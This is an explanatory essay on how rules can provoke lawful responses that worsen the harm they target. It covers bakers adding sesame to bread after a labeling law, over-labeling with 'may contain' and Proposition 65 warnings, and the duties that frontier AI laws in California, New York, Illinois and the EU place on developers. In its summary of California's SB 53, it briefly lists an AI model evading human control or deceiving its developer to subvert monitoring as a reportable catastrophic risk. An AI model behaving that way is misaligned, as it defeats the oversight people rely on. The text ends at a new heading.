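# How AI safety rules can push companies toward riskier conduct

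## What counts as a perverse response to a rule, and which AI rules are at issue?

A perverse compliance response occurs when a lawful reaction to a rule makes the harm it targets greater than it would have been without the rule. For example, American bakers added sesame to bread after a law required them to label sesame. AI safety rules could prompt similar responses. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the oldest began to apply only in August 2025.

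Under this definition, a response is perverse if it is lawful and the targeted harm is greater than it would have been without the rule. The second condition is harder to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Comparing injuries before and after the rule is not enough, since injuries may rise because an industry is growing, or fall more slowly than they would have without the rule. The definition also covers only the harm the rule is meant to reduce. If a ventilation rule prevents lung disease but raises electricity use, the added electricity use is a side effect, perhaps a bad one, but it does not make the response perverse in this sense.

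### How the most harmful lawful action becomes the cheapest

Suppose that a firm cares only about money. Among the actions open to it under the law, it picks the one with the lowest sum of compliance cost and expected legal loss:

**minimize C(a) + p(a) × D(a), over all actions a in L**

L is the set of lawful actions. C(a) is the cost of action a to the firm, including lost sales. The probability that the firm will later have to pay because of a is p(a), and D(a) is the size of the payment. A lawful action can still lead to a payment because courts may award damages for an injury even if no regulation forbade the action that caused it.

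The sum does not include the harm itself, H(a). Harm influences the firm only to the extent that victims or officials can make the firm pay for it. A rule changes the sum or removes actions from L, and the response is perverse when the firm's new choice has a higher H than its old one.

In an invented example, ten people clean metal parts in a workshop. The workshop can use an old solvent with or without ventilation, a newer and more toxic solvent, or a water-based cleaner. Losing a lawsuit would cost it $1 million. The new solvent causes illness twice as often as the old one, but the workshop is no more likely to lose a lawsuit over it, because the illness takes decades to appear and is hard to trace.

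| Way of working | Yearly cost | Expected legal loss | Total | Illnesses per 1,000 workers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvent, no ventilation | $100,000 | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 | $110,000 | 10 |
| Old solvent, ventilation | $140,000 | 0.4% × $1 million = $4,000 | $144,000 | 4 |
| New solvent, no ventilation | $115,000 | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 | $125,000 | 20 |
| Water-based cleaner | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 | 0 |

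With no rule, the workshop uses the old solvent without ventilation, at a total cost of $110,000. The legislature then forbids using the old solvent without ventilation, expecting workshops to install ventilation and cut illness from 10 cases to 4. But adding ventilation would raise the total cost to $144,000, while using the new solvent, which the rule does not cover, would cost $125,000. The workshop switches to the new solvent, and the rate of illness doubles.

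The workshop would ventilate if doing so added less than $21,000 a year to its costs instead of $40,000, or if the yearly chance of losing a lawsuit over the new solvent were above 2.9 percent. A heavier fine for using the old solvent unventilated would have no effect, because the workshop has already stopped using it.

That is one practical reason to distinguish perverse responses from violations. A workshop that secretly carried on as before would be breaking the law, and the usual remedy is inspections and fines. Compliance on paper differs from both. If the rule required workshops only to install fans, an owner could install them and leave them off, and illness would stay at 10 cases, the same as without the rule. A high cost doesn't make a response perverse either. A workshop that did ventilate would pay $34,000 more a year in total to prevent 0.06 cases among its ten workers, or about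 $570,000 per case. A critic might call that a poor bargain, but it would still reduce the harm.

Firms also differ, and some workshops may be able to ventilate cheaply because they already have ceiling ducts. If every workshop is the same size and either ventilates or switches solvents, total illness rises above its level before the rule only when more than 37.5 percent of them switch. Below that share, the rule still reduces total illness even though some firms respond perversely. Perverse responses in a few firms are therefore not enough to show that a rule backfired.

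### Observed, modeled, argued

The workshop example is a simplified model. Real managers also worry about reputation and misjudge probabilities, and some would refuse the toxic solvent at any price. The reliability of a claim about perverse responses depends on its source, so it helps to distinguish three grades of evidence.

Evidence is *observed* when someone has measured the response in real firms. It may still cover only half of the definition, showing that companies reacted but leaving the extra harm to be inferred. For example, an investigator can count the products that companies changed after a rule without knowing how many people the changes hurt.

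*Modeled* evidence comes from a formal model or a simulation. It shows that a perverse response follows from stated assumptions and can identify which numbers matter, such as the 2.9 percent above, but it cannot show how often real firms meet those assumptions.

A claim is *argued* when someone infers the response from incentives alone. Such claims are easy to make, because an ingenious reader can find a bad incentive in almost any statute, and companies that dislike a rule have reason to look for one. But they are also the only warning available before a rule takes effect, and much frontier AI law has not yet taken effect.

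### The four enacted laws

Three of the four laws come from American states. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, described their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. John Bailey examined all three in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

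California's SB 53 set the pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

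A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

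The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of the developer using a model inside the company. No clause sets a minimum level of safety that every model must reach. The company chooses the level, and the state can then fine it for failing to follow its own framework.

Specific events trigger other duties. Releasing a model to outside users triggers a public transparency report, in which large developers summarize their risk assessments. Discovering a "critical safety incident" triggers a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most incidents on the statutory list involve actual harm, such as injury or death after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates materially greater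 catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Frontier developers below the revenue line must also provide incident reports and a basic transparency report. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it adds nothing to D for smaller companies.

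New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier text with one that follows California's closely, often word for word, and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It adds a requirement that large developers have a disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It also lets a new office within the Department of Financial Services write rules, including further reporting requirements, so the state can respond to some unforeseen reactions without a new statute.

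Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is strict enough. The developer pays for the audit, but neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation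 with heavy industry influence.

The EU's AI Act covers more companies. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* puts the compute threshold for this class at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and notes that a provider may argue to the Commission that its model presents no such risk.

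Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The largest difference from the state laws is that providers must mitigate risks whether or not they have promised to. They may rely on codes of practice to show that they comply.

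These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

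| Law | Applies from | Incident report due | Highest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation | AGORA; DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | New York State Senate |
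| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*; Wilson Sonsini |

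In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to face it. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. In the formula, low fines give a company little reason to obey and equally little reason to rearrange its business to escape them. This incentive argument leaves out bad publicity and ordinary lawsuits. The state laws do not displace those lawsuits, which could cost far more than any of these fines after a catastrophe.

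Observed evidence of how companies respond to the rules will come slowly. California's emergency office must produce yearly reports on critical safety incidents beginning January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029. All three states will anonymize and aggregate the incident data, so outsiders will have trouble using the reports to trace how any one company changed its conduct.

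### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

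In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such an act. Their draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress has not created a national standard since. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the elections could still lead to a federal standard.

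The state legislatures planned for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that officials have designated as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois extends this option to its whole act if the federal standard also requires independent audits. A federal freeze, however, could suspend state requirements without replacing them with anything equivalent. If Congress passed one soon, it could halt the New York and Illinois laws before anyone could see how companies respond to them.

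## Why did bakers add sesame to bread after a law meant to protect people allergic to it?

Bakers added sesame because a new labeling law made stray traces of it a legal risk in any bread that did not list it as an ingredient. Many bakeries make seeded and plain buns on the same equipment. Some found it cheaper to mix a little sesame flour into the plain buns and list it on the label than to keep the seeds out.

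The law, the Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research (FASTER) Act of 2021, made sesame the ninth major allergen that makers of packaged food must identify on their labels, effective January 1, 2023. A 2004 statute already covered the other eight, including milk, peanuts and wheat. Before the FASTER Act, sesame had to appear in ingredient lists with a few exceptions, according to *The FASTER Act* by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law. The exceptions mattered to allergic people because a maker could list a blend containing sesame as "spice", according to Michigan Public's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed*. *Prevalence and Severity of Sesame Allergy in the United States* (Warren, Chadha, Sicherer and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 0.23 percent of Americans have a sesame allergy with convincing symptoms. Its broadest estimate,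 0.49 percent, comes to more than 1.5 million people.

A baker who leaves sesame off the label must take steps to prevent cross-contact, the accidental transfer of an allergen from one food to another, for instance on a shared conveyor belt. If traces of sesame turn up anyway, the baker may have to recall the product. Printing "may contain sesame" on the bag is voluntary and does not remove the duty to prevent cross-contact, as the Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* explained shortly before the law took effect. The FDA also has not set an amount of sesame small enough to ignore, so a baker cannot know in advance how much cleaning is enough.

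Listing sesame as an ingredient removes that uncertainty. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that had campaigned for sesame labeling, wrote in comments to the FDA that a food will not face a recall over an allergen's presence once its label declares that allergen as an ingredient (CSPI, 2026).

### The baker's three options

*Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, 2025) describes three ways a company that makes products with and without sesame can reduce its recall risk. The company can remove sesame from everything, keep making both kinds of product and prevent cross-contact, or add sesame to everything and declare it on the label.

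We can compare them using the cost formula from the workshop example. Suppose a bakery sells $20 million of plain buns a year at a 10 percent profit margin, earns another $600,000 a year from seeded buns, and would lose $2 million in a recall. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Option | Yearly cost | Expected recall loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop making seeded buns | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
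| Separate the production lines | $500,000 | 2% × $2 million = $40,000 | $540,000 |
| Add sesame to the plain buns and declare it | $50,000 | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 | $70,000 |

The $50,000 in the last row is $20,000 for sesame flour and new labels plus $30,000 in lost profit. The lost profit assumes that 0.5 percent of people are allergic and that each takes a household of three to another brand, which costs the bakery 1.5 percent of its plain-bun sales. The remaining 1 percent chance of a recall allows for printing errors.

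Adding sesame is much cheaper than running separate lines, and customers have little power to change that. The bakery would have to lose 25 percent of its plain-bun sales before separate lines became the cheaper choice. Heavier penalties for undeclared sesame would make separate lines even less attractive, because even a careful bakery that uses them sometimes lets a seed through and is penalized for it. If a recall cost $4 million, separate lines would cost $580,000 and added sesame $90,000, increasing the gap by $20,000.

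A bakery that earned only $50,000 a year from seeded buns would drop them instead, and its allergic customers would be better off.

Several companies said they added sesame because of cross-contact. Olive Garden told the Los Angeles Times that it was adding "a minimal amount of sesame flour" to its breadsticks because of possible cross-contamination at the bakery. United States Bakery, which operates in California and the Northwest, told customers in March 2022 that it would add sesame flour to all its hamburger and hot dog buns and rolls. Chick-fil-A and Wendy's also added sesame to their buns. The labeling rules for packaged food do not cover most restaurant meals, but Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues suggest that the restaurant chains' suppliers may have sold the same bread to grocery stores.

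Kellogg's had done something similar in 2016, when it added small amounts of peanut flour to some of its crackers and cookies and updated the labels, which led to protests. Peanuts had been on the list of major allergens since 2004.

### Changes in ingredient lists

To find out how common the practice was, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues used a Department of Agriculture database of branded foods that make up about 85 percent of American food and beverage sales. When a manufacturer changes a recipe, the database links the new ingredient list to the old one and dates the change. The researchers took every product that had listed sesame at some point between 2017 and October 2024, then counted how often manufacturers added it to a recipe or removed it.

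More than 95 percent of these products listed sesame in every version. Among the rest, the study found 240 additions of sesame and 182 removals. Companies made 59 percent of the additions and half of the removals in 2023, the year the federal law took effect. A 2019 Illinois sesame-labeling law had drawn only a modest response.

Breads and buns made up 69 percent of the additions (roughly 166) and 30 percent of the removals (roughly 55). In all other foods together, removals outnumbered additions by about 127 to 74. Bakeries therefore did most of the adding, which fits the cost explanation, since loose seeds and flour are hard to keep off shared equipment.

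The form of sesame that companies added supports the same conclusion. Sesame flour accounted for 20 percent of the additions but only 1 percent of the removals, or about 48 products against 2. A small amount of flour is unlikely to change how bread looks or tastes, so a company has little culinary reason to add it. In one store-brand whole wheat loaf, the only change to the ingredient list was the addition of "sesame seeds" at the end, after the preservatives and vinegar. Labels list ingredients from most to least, so the loaf contained very little sesame.

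The study also found that the FDA recorded 115 sesame-related recalls by 55 firms between January 2012 and September 2024, with 46 percent of them in 2023. Twenty-six firms recalled products that year, and 14 did so in the first nine months of 2024. The increase shows that bakers had some reason to fear recalls. It doesn't show that more sesame was getting into food by accident, because the law had just given companies a new reason to recall products.

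In these figures, a national brand of hamburger buns counts the same as a loaf that hardly anyone buys. The researchers note that many of the changed products were major brands or store brands, but they did not calculate their share of the market. They could detect a change only where the database held at least two versions of a recipe, so they may have missed some early changes. They also had no comparison group, such as a similar ingredient that the law did not affect. The timing and the companies' own explanations leave little doubt that the law caused many of the additions, but some of the 240 may have had other causes.

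### Did the added sesame cause more allergic reactions?

The ingredient study did not measure allergic reactions, so it cannot show whether adding sesame was a perverse response. That depends on how often people reacted to sesame they did not know they were eating.

Added sesame could well cause some allergic reactions. People who have bought the same bread for years may not reread the label, and children often eat bread someone else bought. Pan-O-Gold Baking, which supplies schools across the Midwest, was among the companies that added sesame. Priscilla Hernandez, whose 11-year-old son is allergic, told Michigan Public that sesame flour is worse than seeds in one respect, because nobody can see or smell it. Her son once went to the emergency room after eating a breadstick with sesame at school, although it is unclear whether the law was the reason it contained sesame.

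A company that adds sesame can also forget to declare it. On October 22, 2026, WinCo Foods recalled hoagie rolls from its stores in seven western states because the packaging did not list the sesame flour in them, according to FDA's *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (2026). The manufacturer was United States Bakery, which had announced in 2022 that it would add sesame flour to its buns and rolls to reduce the risk of reactions. The notice mentioned no illnesses. According to CSPI, labeling errors and wrong ingredients already cause most allergen recalls, while problems with cross-contact controls cause 16.7 percent.

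But the law probably prevented reactions too. Companies can no longer list sesame only as "spice". FDA Commissioner Robert Califf (2023) acknowledged in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* that some companies took sesame out of their products and others set aside sesame-free equipment or whole facilities. Even the added sesame may have protected a few people. Before 2023, a plain bun from a shared line could carry traces of sesame with no warning to the most sensitive customers. Now that sesame is an ingredient, it appears on the label, and those customers can avoid the bun.

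Companies were observed adding sesame in response to the law, but the claim that more people had reactions as a result rests on argument. Without counts of reactions before and after the law, we can't tell whether it led to more or fewer. The loss of choice is easier to establish, since families had to give up breads they had relied on. Califf wrote that he doubted anyone had foreseen fewer safe products for people with sesame allergies. Whether that loss counts as part of the harm the law was meant to prevent depends on how broadly one reads its purpose.

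### Bakers, patients and the FDA

Bakers argued that they had no practical alternative to adding sesame. Eric Dell, the president of the American Bakers Association, wrote to lawmakers that sesame seeds are small and light and get into crevices that workers cannot easily reach. He said the FDA typically expects a recall over traces of an allergen even when the package has a "may contain" warning, and that not every bakery can build a separate facility. Pan-O-Gold's food safety manager told a parent that the company's bakeries were not set up for the cleaning required. Nathan Mirdamadi, a food safety consultant, compared the new duty to asking bakers to "go to the beach and remove all the sand".

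More cleaning can also create a hazard. Washing equipment with water leaves moisture, which can let *Salmonella* grow in a plant that makes dry foods, as Mirdamadi explained in BakeryandSnacks' *FDA allergen threshold guidance could reduce liability for food brands* (2026).

Sarah Sorscher of CSPI called adding sesame "a quick and dirty approach to avoiding investments in food safety". In CSPI's *FDA urged to prohibit food companies from intentionally adding an allergen, sesame*, she warned that companies could do the same with peanuts or milk instead of cleaning their lines. The sesame-free facilities that Califf described show that some manufacturers could separate production. That partly supports the patients' side, though a bakery like Pan-O-Gold may not have been able to afford it.

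CSPI petitioned the FDA in January 2023 to declare the practice illegal. It argued that food safety rules already require manufacturers to reduce allergen risks, so a company cannot satisfy them by adding the allergen to the food. Other groups backed the petition that March in a joint letter, AAFA's *Support for Petition Urging FDA to Stop the Practice of Adding Sesame* (2023).

In July the FDA refused to ban companies from adding sesame in this way. The patient group Food Allergy Research & Education (FARE, 2023) said it was "profoundly disappointed", but welcomed the FDA's agreement that companies cannot deal with cross-contact just by naming the allergen on the label. Bakers therefore could not list sesame when the recipe contained none, so a baker who wanted the legal protection of a declared ingredient had to put real sesame in the bread.

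The FDA has held that adding sesame and declaring it on the label complies with the law, but the agency does not support the result. In draft guidance, it encouraged companies to prevent cross-contact instead. Such guidance is not binding and does not change the costs in the table.

### Thresholds and other remedies

The bakers would prefer that the FDA set a threshold below which traces of sesame would not require a recall. Dell told Michigan Public that bakers would then probably have no need to add sesame. In the formula, a threshold would lower the chance of a recall for a bakery that cleans well but not perfectly. It would also give the bakery a target to test its cleaning against.

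An expert committee of two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, has proposed threshold doses, including 2 milligrams of protein for sesame, according to Allergic Living's *FDA Weighs Moving Food Allergen Warnings to Thresholds System* (2026). At that dose, about 95 percent of people with a sesame allergy are unlikely to react. Allergists expect most reactions among the other 5 percent to be mild, but patients cannot easily tell which group they are in. One parent at an FDA listening session said she was not sure she would trust anyone to risk her child's life with a threshold.

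CSPI wants a stricter limit for warning labels, based on the dose at which only 1 percent of allergic people react. For peanut, the committee estimated that 2.3 in 1,000 allergic people would have anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction, at the dose at which 5 percent react, compared with 0.4 in 1,000 at the 1 percent dose. It chose the higher dose partly because even the best commercial tests could not reliably detect the lower one. A limit that bakers cannot verify would bring back some of the uncertainty that led them to add sesame.

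Another proposal is to standardize "may contain" warnings and base them on a proper risk assessment. CSPI supports this but doubts it would stop companies from adding sesame. A warning would not protect a company from a recall, so companies that add sesame to avoid recalls would have little reason to stop. The FDA could make the warning a safe harbor, but then companies could print it and spend less on keeping allergens out. CSPI opposes relying on the warnings in that way.

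Support for allergen thresholds has grown over the past decade. When the FDA asked for comments in 2012 and 2013, it received 405 submissions, more than half from consumers who opposed the idea, according to FDA's *Virtual Public Meeting and Listening Session on Food Allergen Thresholds* (2026). At the February 2026 meeting, most speakers supported it. Two food lawyers, Lewis and Starr (2026), reported that July in *FDA's Allergen Agenda Is Expanding* that several participants had cited sesame as a cautionary example. By then the FDA had still not adopted a threshold, companies' duties had not changed, and it was still legal to add sesame to bread and declare it.

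## When do warning duties produce labels that no longer inform?

Warnings stop informing people when the law punishes a company for leaving one out but lets it add a needless one at almost no cost. A company that is unsure whether its product needs a warning will then print one to be safe, which is called over-labeling. Unlike adding sesame to bread, over-labeling doesn't change the product. Any harm comes from how people read the labels, or from precautions the company drops once it has a label to rely on.

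Suppose a warning costs a company $1,000 in printing and lost sales, and leaving one off a dangerous product costs $200,000 in court. Warning is then cheaper whenever the chance that the product is dangerous is above 0.5 percent, so the company may label 199 safe products to cover one dangerous one. If a needless warning carried a $20,000 penalty, the cutoff would rise to about 9.5 percent. The company would then drop many needless labels, but also some on products that turn out to be dangerous.

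### How a warning loses information

In a hypothetical shop, 50 of the 1,000 foods on sale contain traces of an allergen. Manufacturers know roughly which foods are risky and put warnings on 45 of the 50. The table shows what happens as they add the same warning to more safe foods.

| Foods with a warning | Chance that a labeled food contains the allergen | Chance that an unlabeled food contains it |
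|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 9% | 1% |
| 900 | 5% | 5% |

The same 45 dangerous foods carry a warning in every row. But in the last row, a labeled food is no more likely to contain the allergen than an unlabeled one, so reading the label is a waste of time.

A useless label is not in itself a perverse response. A shopper who ignores every warning faces the same 50 dangerous foods as without labels, and one who heeds half the warnings faces about 28. Warnings leave a shopper worse off only if they also change behavior in some other way. Manufacturers might clean their equipment less because the label protects them. For a shopper who ignores half the warnings, the number of dangerous labeled foods would have to more than double, from 45 to over 90, before she was worse off than without labels. Shoppers might also take a missing warning as a promise of safety and eat foods they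 used to avoid.

### Bimbo's sesame labels

Bimbo Bakeries USA, which calls itself the country's largest commercial baker, went beyond warnings and declared allergens that were not in its recipes. In a letter dated June 17, 2024 (*Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc. MARCS-CMS 672140*), the FDA objected to four Sara Lee breads whose labels listed sesame and a Brownberry loaf whose label listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts. The agency called the labels "false or misleading" and mentioned seizure and injunction as possible consequences.

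Bimbo replied on July 1 that it made the four breads with sesame at some bakeries and without it at others, and used one national label for both. Food Business News reported the company's explanation. After the 2021 sesame law, Bimbo moved some products and set up separate lines where it could, but it still found traces of sesame in breads that shared a line with seeded products, so it added sesame to those breads. Its Phoenix bakery used no sesame on its bread line, so the same breads were sesame-free there but were packed in bags labeled as containing sesame.

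When a company uses the same bag for bread made with and without sesame, either label will be wrong for some loaves. Leaving sesame off could kill a customer and would force a recall, while declaring it on every bag leads allergic customers to avoid bread they could have eaten. Steven Gendel, a former FDA allergen coordinator, said in Allergic Living's *FDA to Bimbo Bakeries* (2024) that the company could have used a "may contain" warning if cross-contact was a genuine concern. But that warning would not have worked on a bag also used for bread baked with sesame, because the label has to declare sesame as an ingredient. Bimbo needed either different bags for different bakeries or one recipe everywhere.

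Bimbo argued that different labels on the same product would confuse people with sesame allergies, according to Allergic Living's *Bimbo Bakeries Stands Up to FDA on ‘False’ Sesame Labels* (2024). The argument has some merit, because a customer who learned in Arizona that a bread was safe might buy it in another state, where it contained sesame. CSPI answered that Bimbo should remove the sesame from every version.

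In October 2024, a year after the Phoenix inspection, Bimbo confirmed that it would keep its sesame labels, though it had corrected the nut labels to list only hazelnut, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame*. CSPI's Sarah Sorscher said it was unusual to see a big company "calling the FDA's bluff".

If the FDA was right about the law, Bimbo's labels were a violation rather than a perverse response. The labels also could not directly cause a sesame reaction. FDA (2024) described the harm as fewer safe foods to choose from and less trust in labels.

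### How much does "may contain" tell an allergic shopper?

The FDA accepts "may contain" warnings for allergen traces that remain despite strong controls. A survey of more than 20,000 American supermarket products found such warnings on 17 percent of them, and on more than half of the products in categories such as cookies and confectionery, according to *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content*.

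The warnings carry some information, but not much. American researchers tested foods for egg, milk and peanut and found a detectable allergen in 5.3 percent of those with a warning and 1.9 percent of similar foods without one (FoodNavigator-USA, *Products carrying “may contain” allergen labels often contaminated, finds study*, 2010). A shopper who obeyed the warnings would have avoided about 18 foods with no detectable allergen for every one that had it. The manufacturer's size was a better guide than the label, since 5.1 percent of foods from small companies were contaminated, against 0.75 percent from large ones. These percentages are based on few contaminated products, perhaps 20 in all.

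Newer Canadian tests gave a similar figure for peanut. Manny, La Vieille and colleagues (2021), in *Peanut and hazelnut occurrence as allergens in foodstuffs with precautionary allergen labeling*, found peanut in 31 of 628 samples with a warning, or 5 percent. Only one of 234 samples sold as "peanut-free" contained any. That claim may have been so reliable because a manufacturer that makes it has something to lose if it is wrong.

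The same warning covered very different hazelnut risks. Manny and colleagues found hazelnut in 42 percent of the chocolate samples with a warning and in none of the cookies, candies or snacks. One chocolate bar contained the equivalent of 1.45 grams of hazelnut per 100 grams, while other batches of the same bar had only traces. The researchers chose foods partly from past recalls, so their figures may not represent what people usually buy.

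Many allergic shoppers disregard the warnings. Graham, Waserman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling*, surveyed 1,080 Canadians who had a food allergy or cared for a child with one. Fifty-four percent had bought products with a warning at least occasionally, and 34 percent thought a warning meant the allergen was absent or unlikely to be present. The share who had bought them was 43 percent among people registered with a national allergy charity and 80 percent in a panel drawn from the general population, so surveys that recruit through patient groups probably understate how common this is. Half of the 63 allergists surveyed said the warnings were not useful in their current form.

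About half of the shoppers said they considered whether they had eaten the product before without a reaction. That experience is weak evidence of safety, because peanut content can vary between batches. Manny and colleagues found 23 products with peanut in at least one batch, and 18 of those also had a batch with no detectable peanut.

So the warnings have lost much of their effect. People who ignore them on chocolate run a real risk, though they would run the same risk if the chocolate had no warning. The studies did not test whether manufacturers clean less once they print a warning, which could make the labels worse than having no labels.

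In July 2026 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, tried to make "may contain" allergen warnings informative again. Its new voluntary guidelines reserve the warnings for cases where a manufacturer has controlled allergens as well as it can and a scientific risk assessment still finds a risk, according to FAO's *Codex adopts new guidance on "may contain" allergen labels* (2026).

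### California's cancer warnings

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Private parties enforce much of it. The California State Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026) explains that anyone acting in the public interest may sue over a missing warning 60 days after giving notice, if no public prosecutor has taken the case. Settlements can include attorneys' fees, but Proposition 65 offers no such reward to anyone who finds a needless warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over one chemical, BPS, in products such as receipt paper and thermal labels.

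The lawsuits do not always serve the law's purpose either. In a 2024 case against Bumble Bee Foods, the court approved a settlement over the state attorney general's objection that it let mercury exposure increase without a warning.

In 2016 the state made over-warning easier. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which administers the law, created a short warning that did not have to name a chemical. It was meant for small packages, but companies also put it on larger products such as refrigerators, luggage and leaf blowers. A guitar maker told the agency it did not expect customers to be exposed to the chemicals in its paint but had warned them "out of an abundance of caution", according to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021).

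Between January 2019 and March 2023, OEHHA sent 40 letters asking businesses about their chemical exposures, 33 of them to users of the short warning. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) reports that most of the businesses did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning. Some never answered, and the agency does not say that it picked the businesses at random, so although the letters show that over-warning happens, they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

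To fix this, OEHHA required companies to name at least one chemical in the warning. A company that has to write "formaldehyde" must first find out whether its product exposes anyone to formaldehyde, and the agency expects some companies to discover that they need no warning. The new rule took effect on January 1, 2025, but companies may use the old wording until 2028, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

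There is also good evidence that Proposition 65 made products safer. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers, 78 percent of whom said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Sixty-three percent of the manufacturers said it also drove changes to products they sold outside California. Their main reason was reluctance to put a cancer warning on a product. People interviewed about their own industry have reason to flatter it, but a separate study of chemical levels in people's bodies supports their account. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* reports that the study found lower exposure to certain listed chemicals in California and nationally, and that its lead author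 attributed the national decline partly to Proposition 65.

The two findings are compatible because a warning reduces some companies' sales far more than others'. A shampoo with a cancer warning may lose customers to the bottle beside it, so its maker has reason to change the formula. A refrigerator with a warning loses few sales, particularly if every other refrigerator has the same one. Over-warning could therefore slowly weaken the incentive to reformulate, because shoppers stop avoiding products with the warning once most products carry it. Reformulation has been observed, at least through companies' own accounts, but this weakening has only been argued for. On present evidence, the law has reduced the harm it targets despite the needless warnings.

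### Labels on AI-generated content

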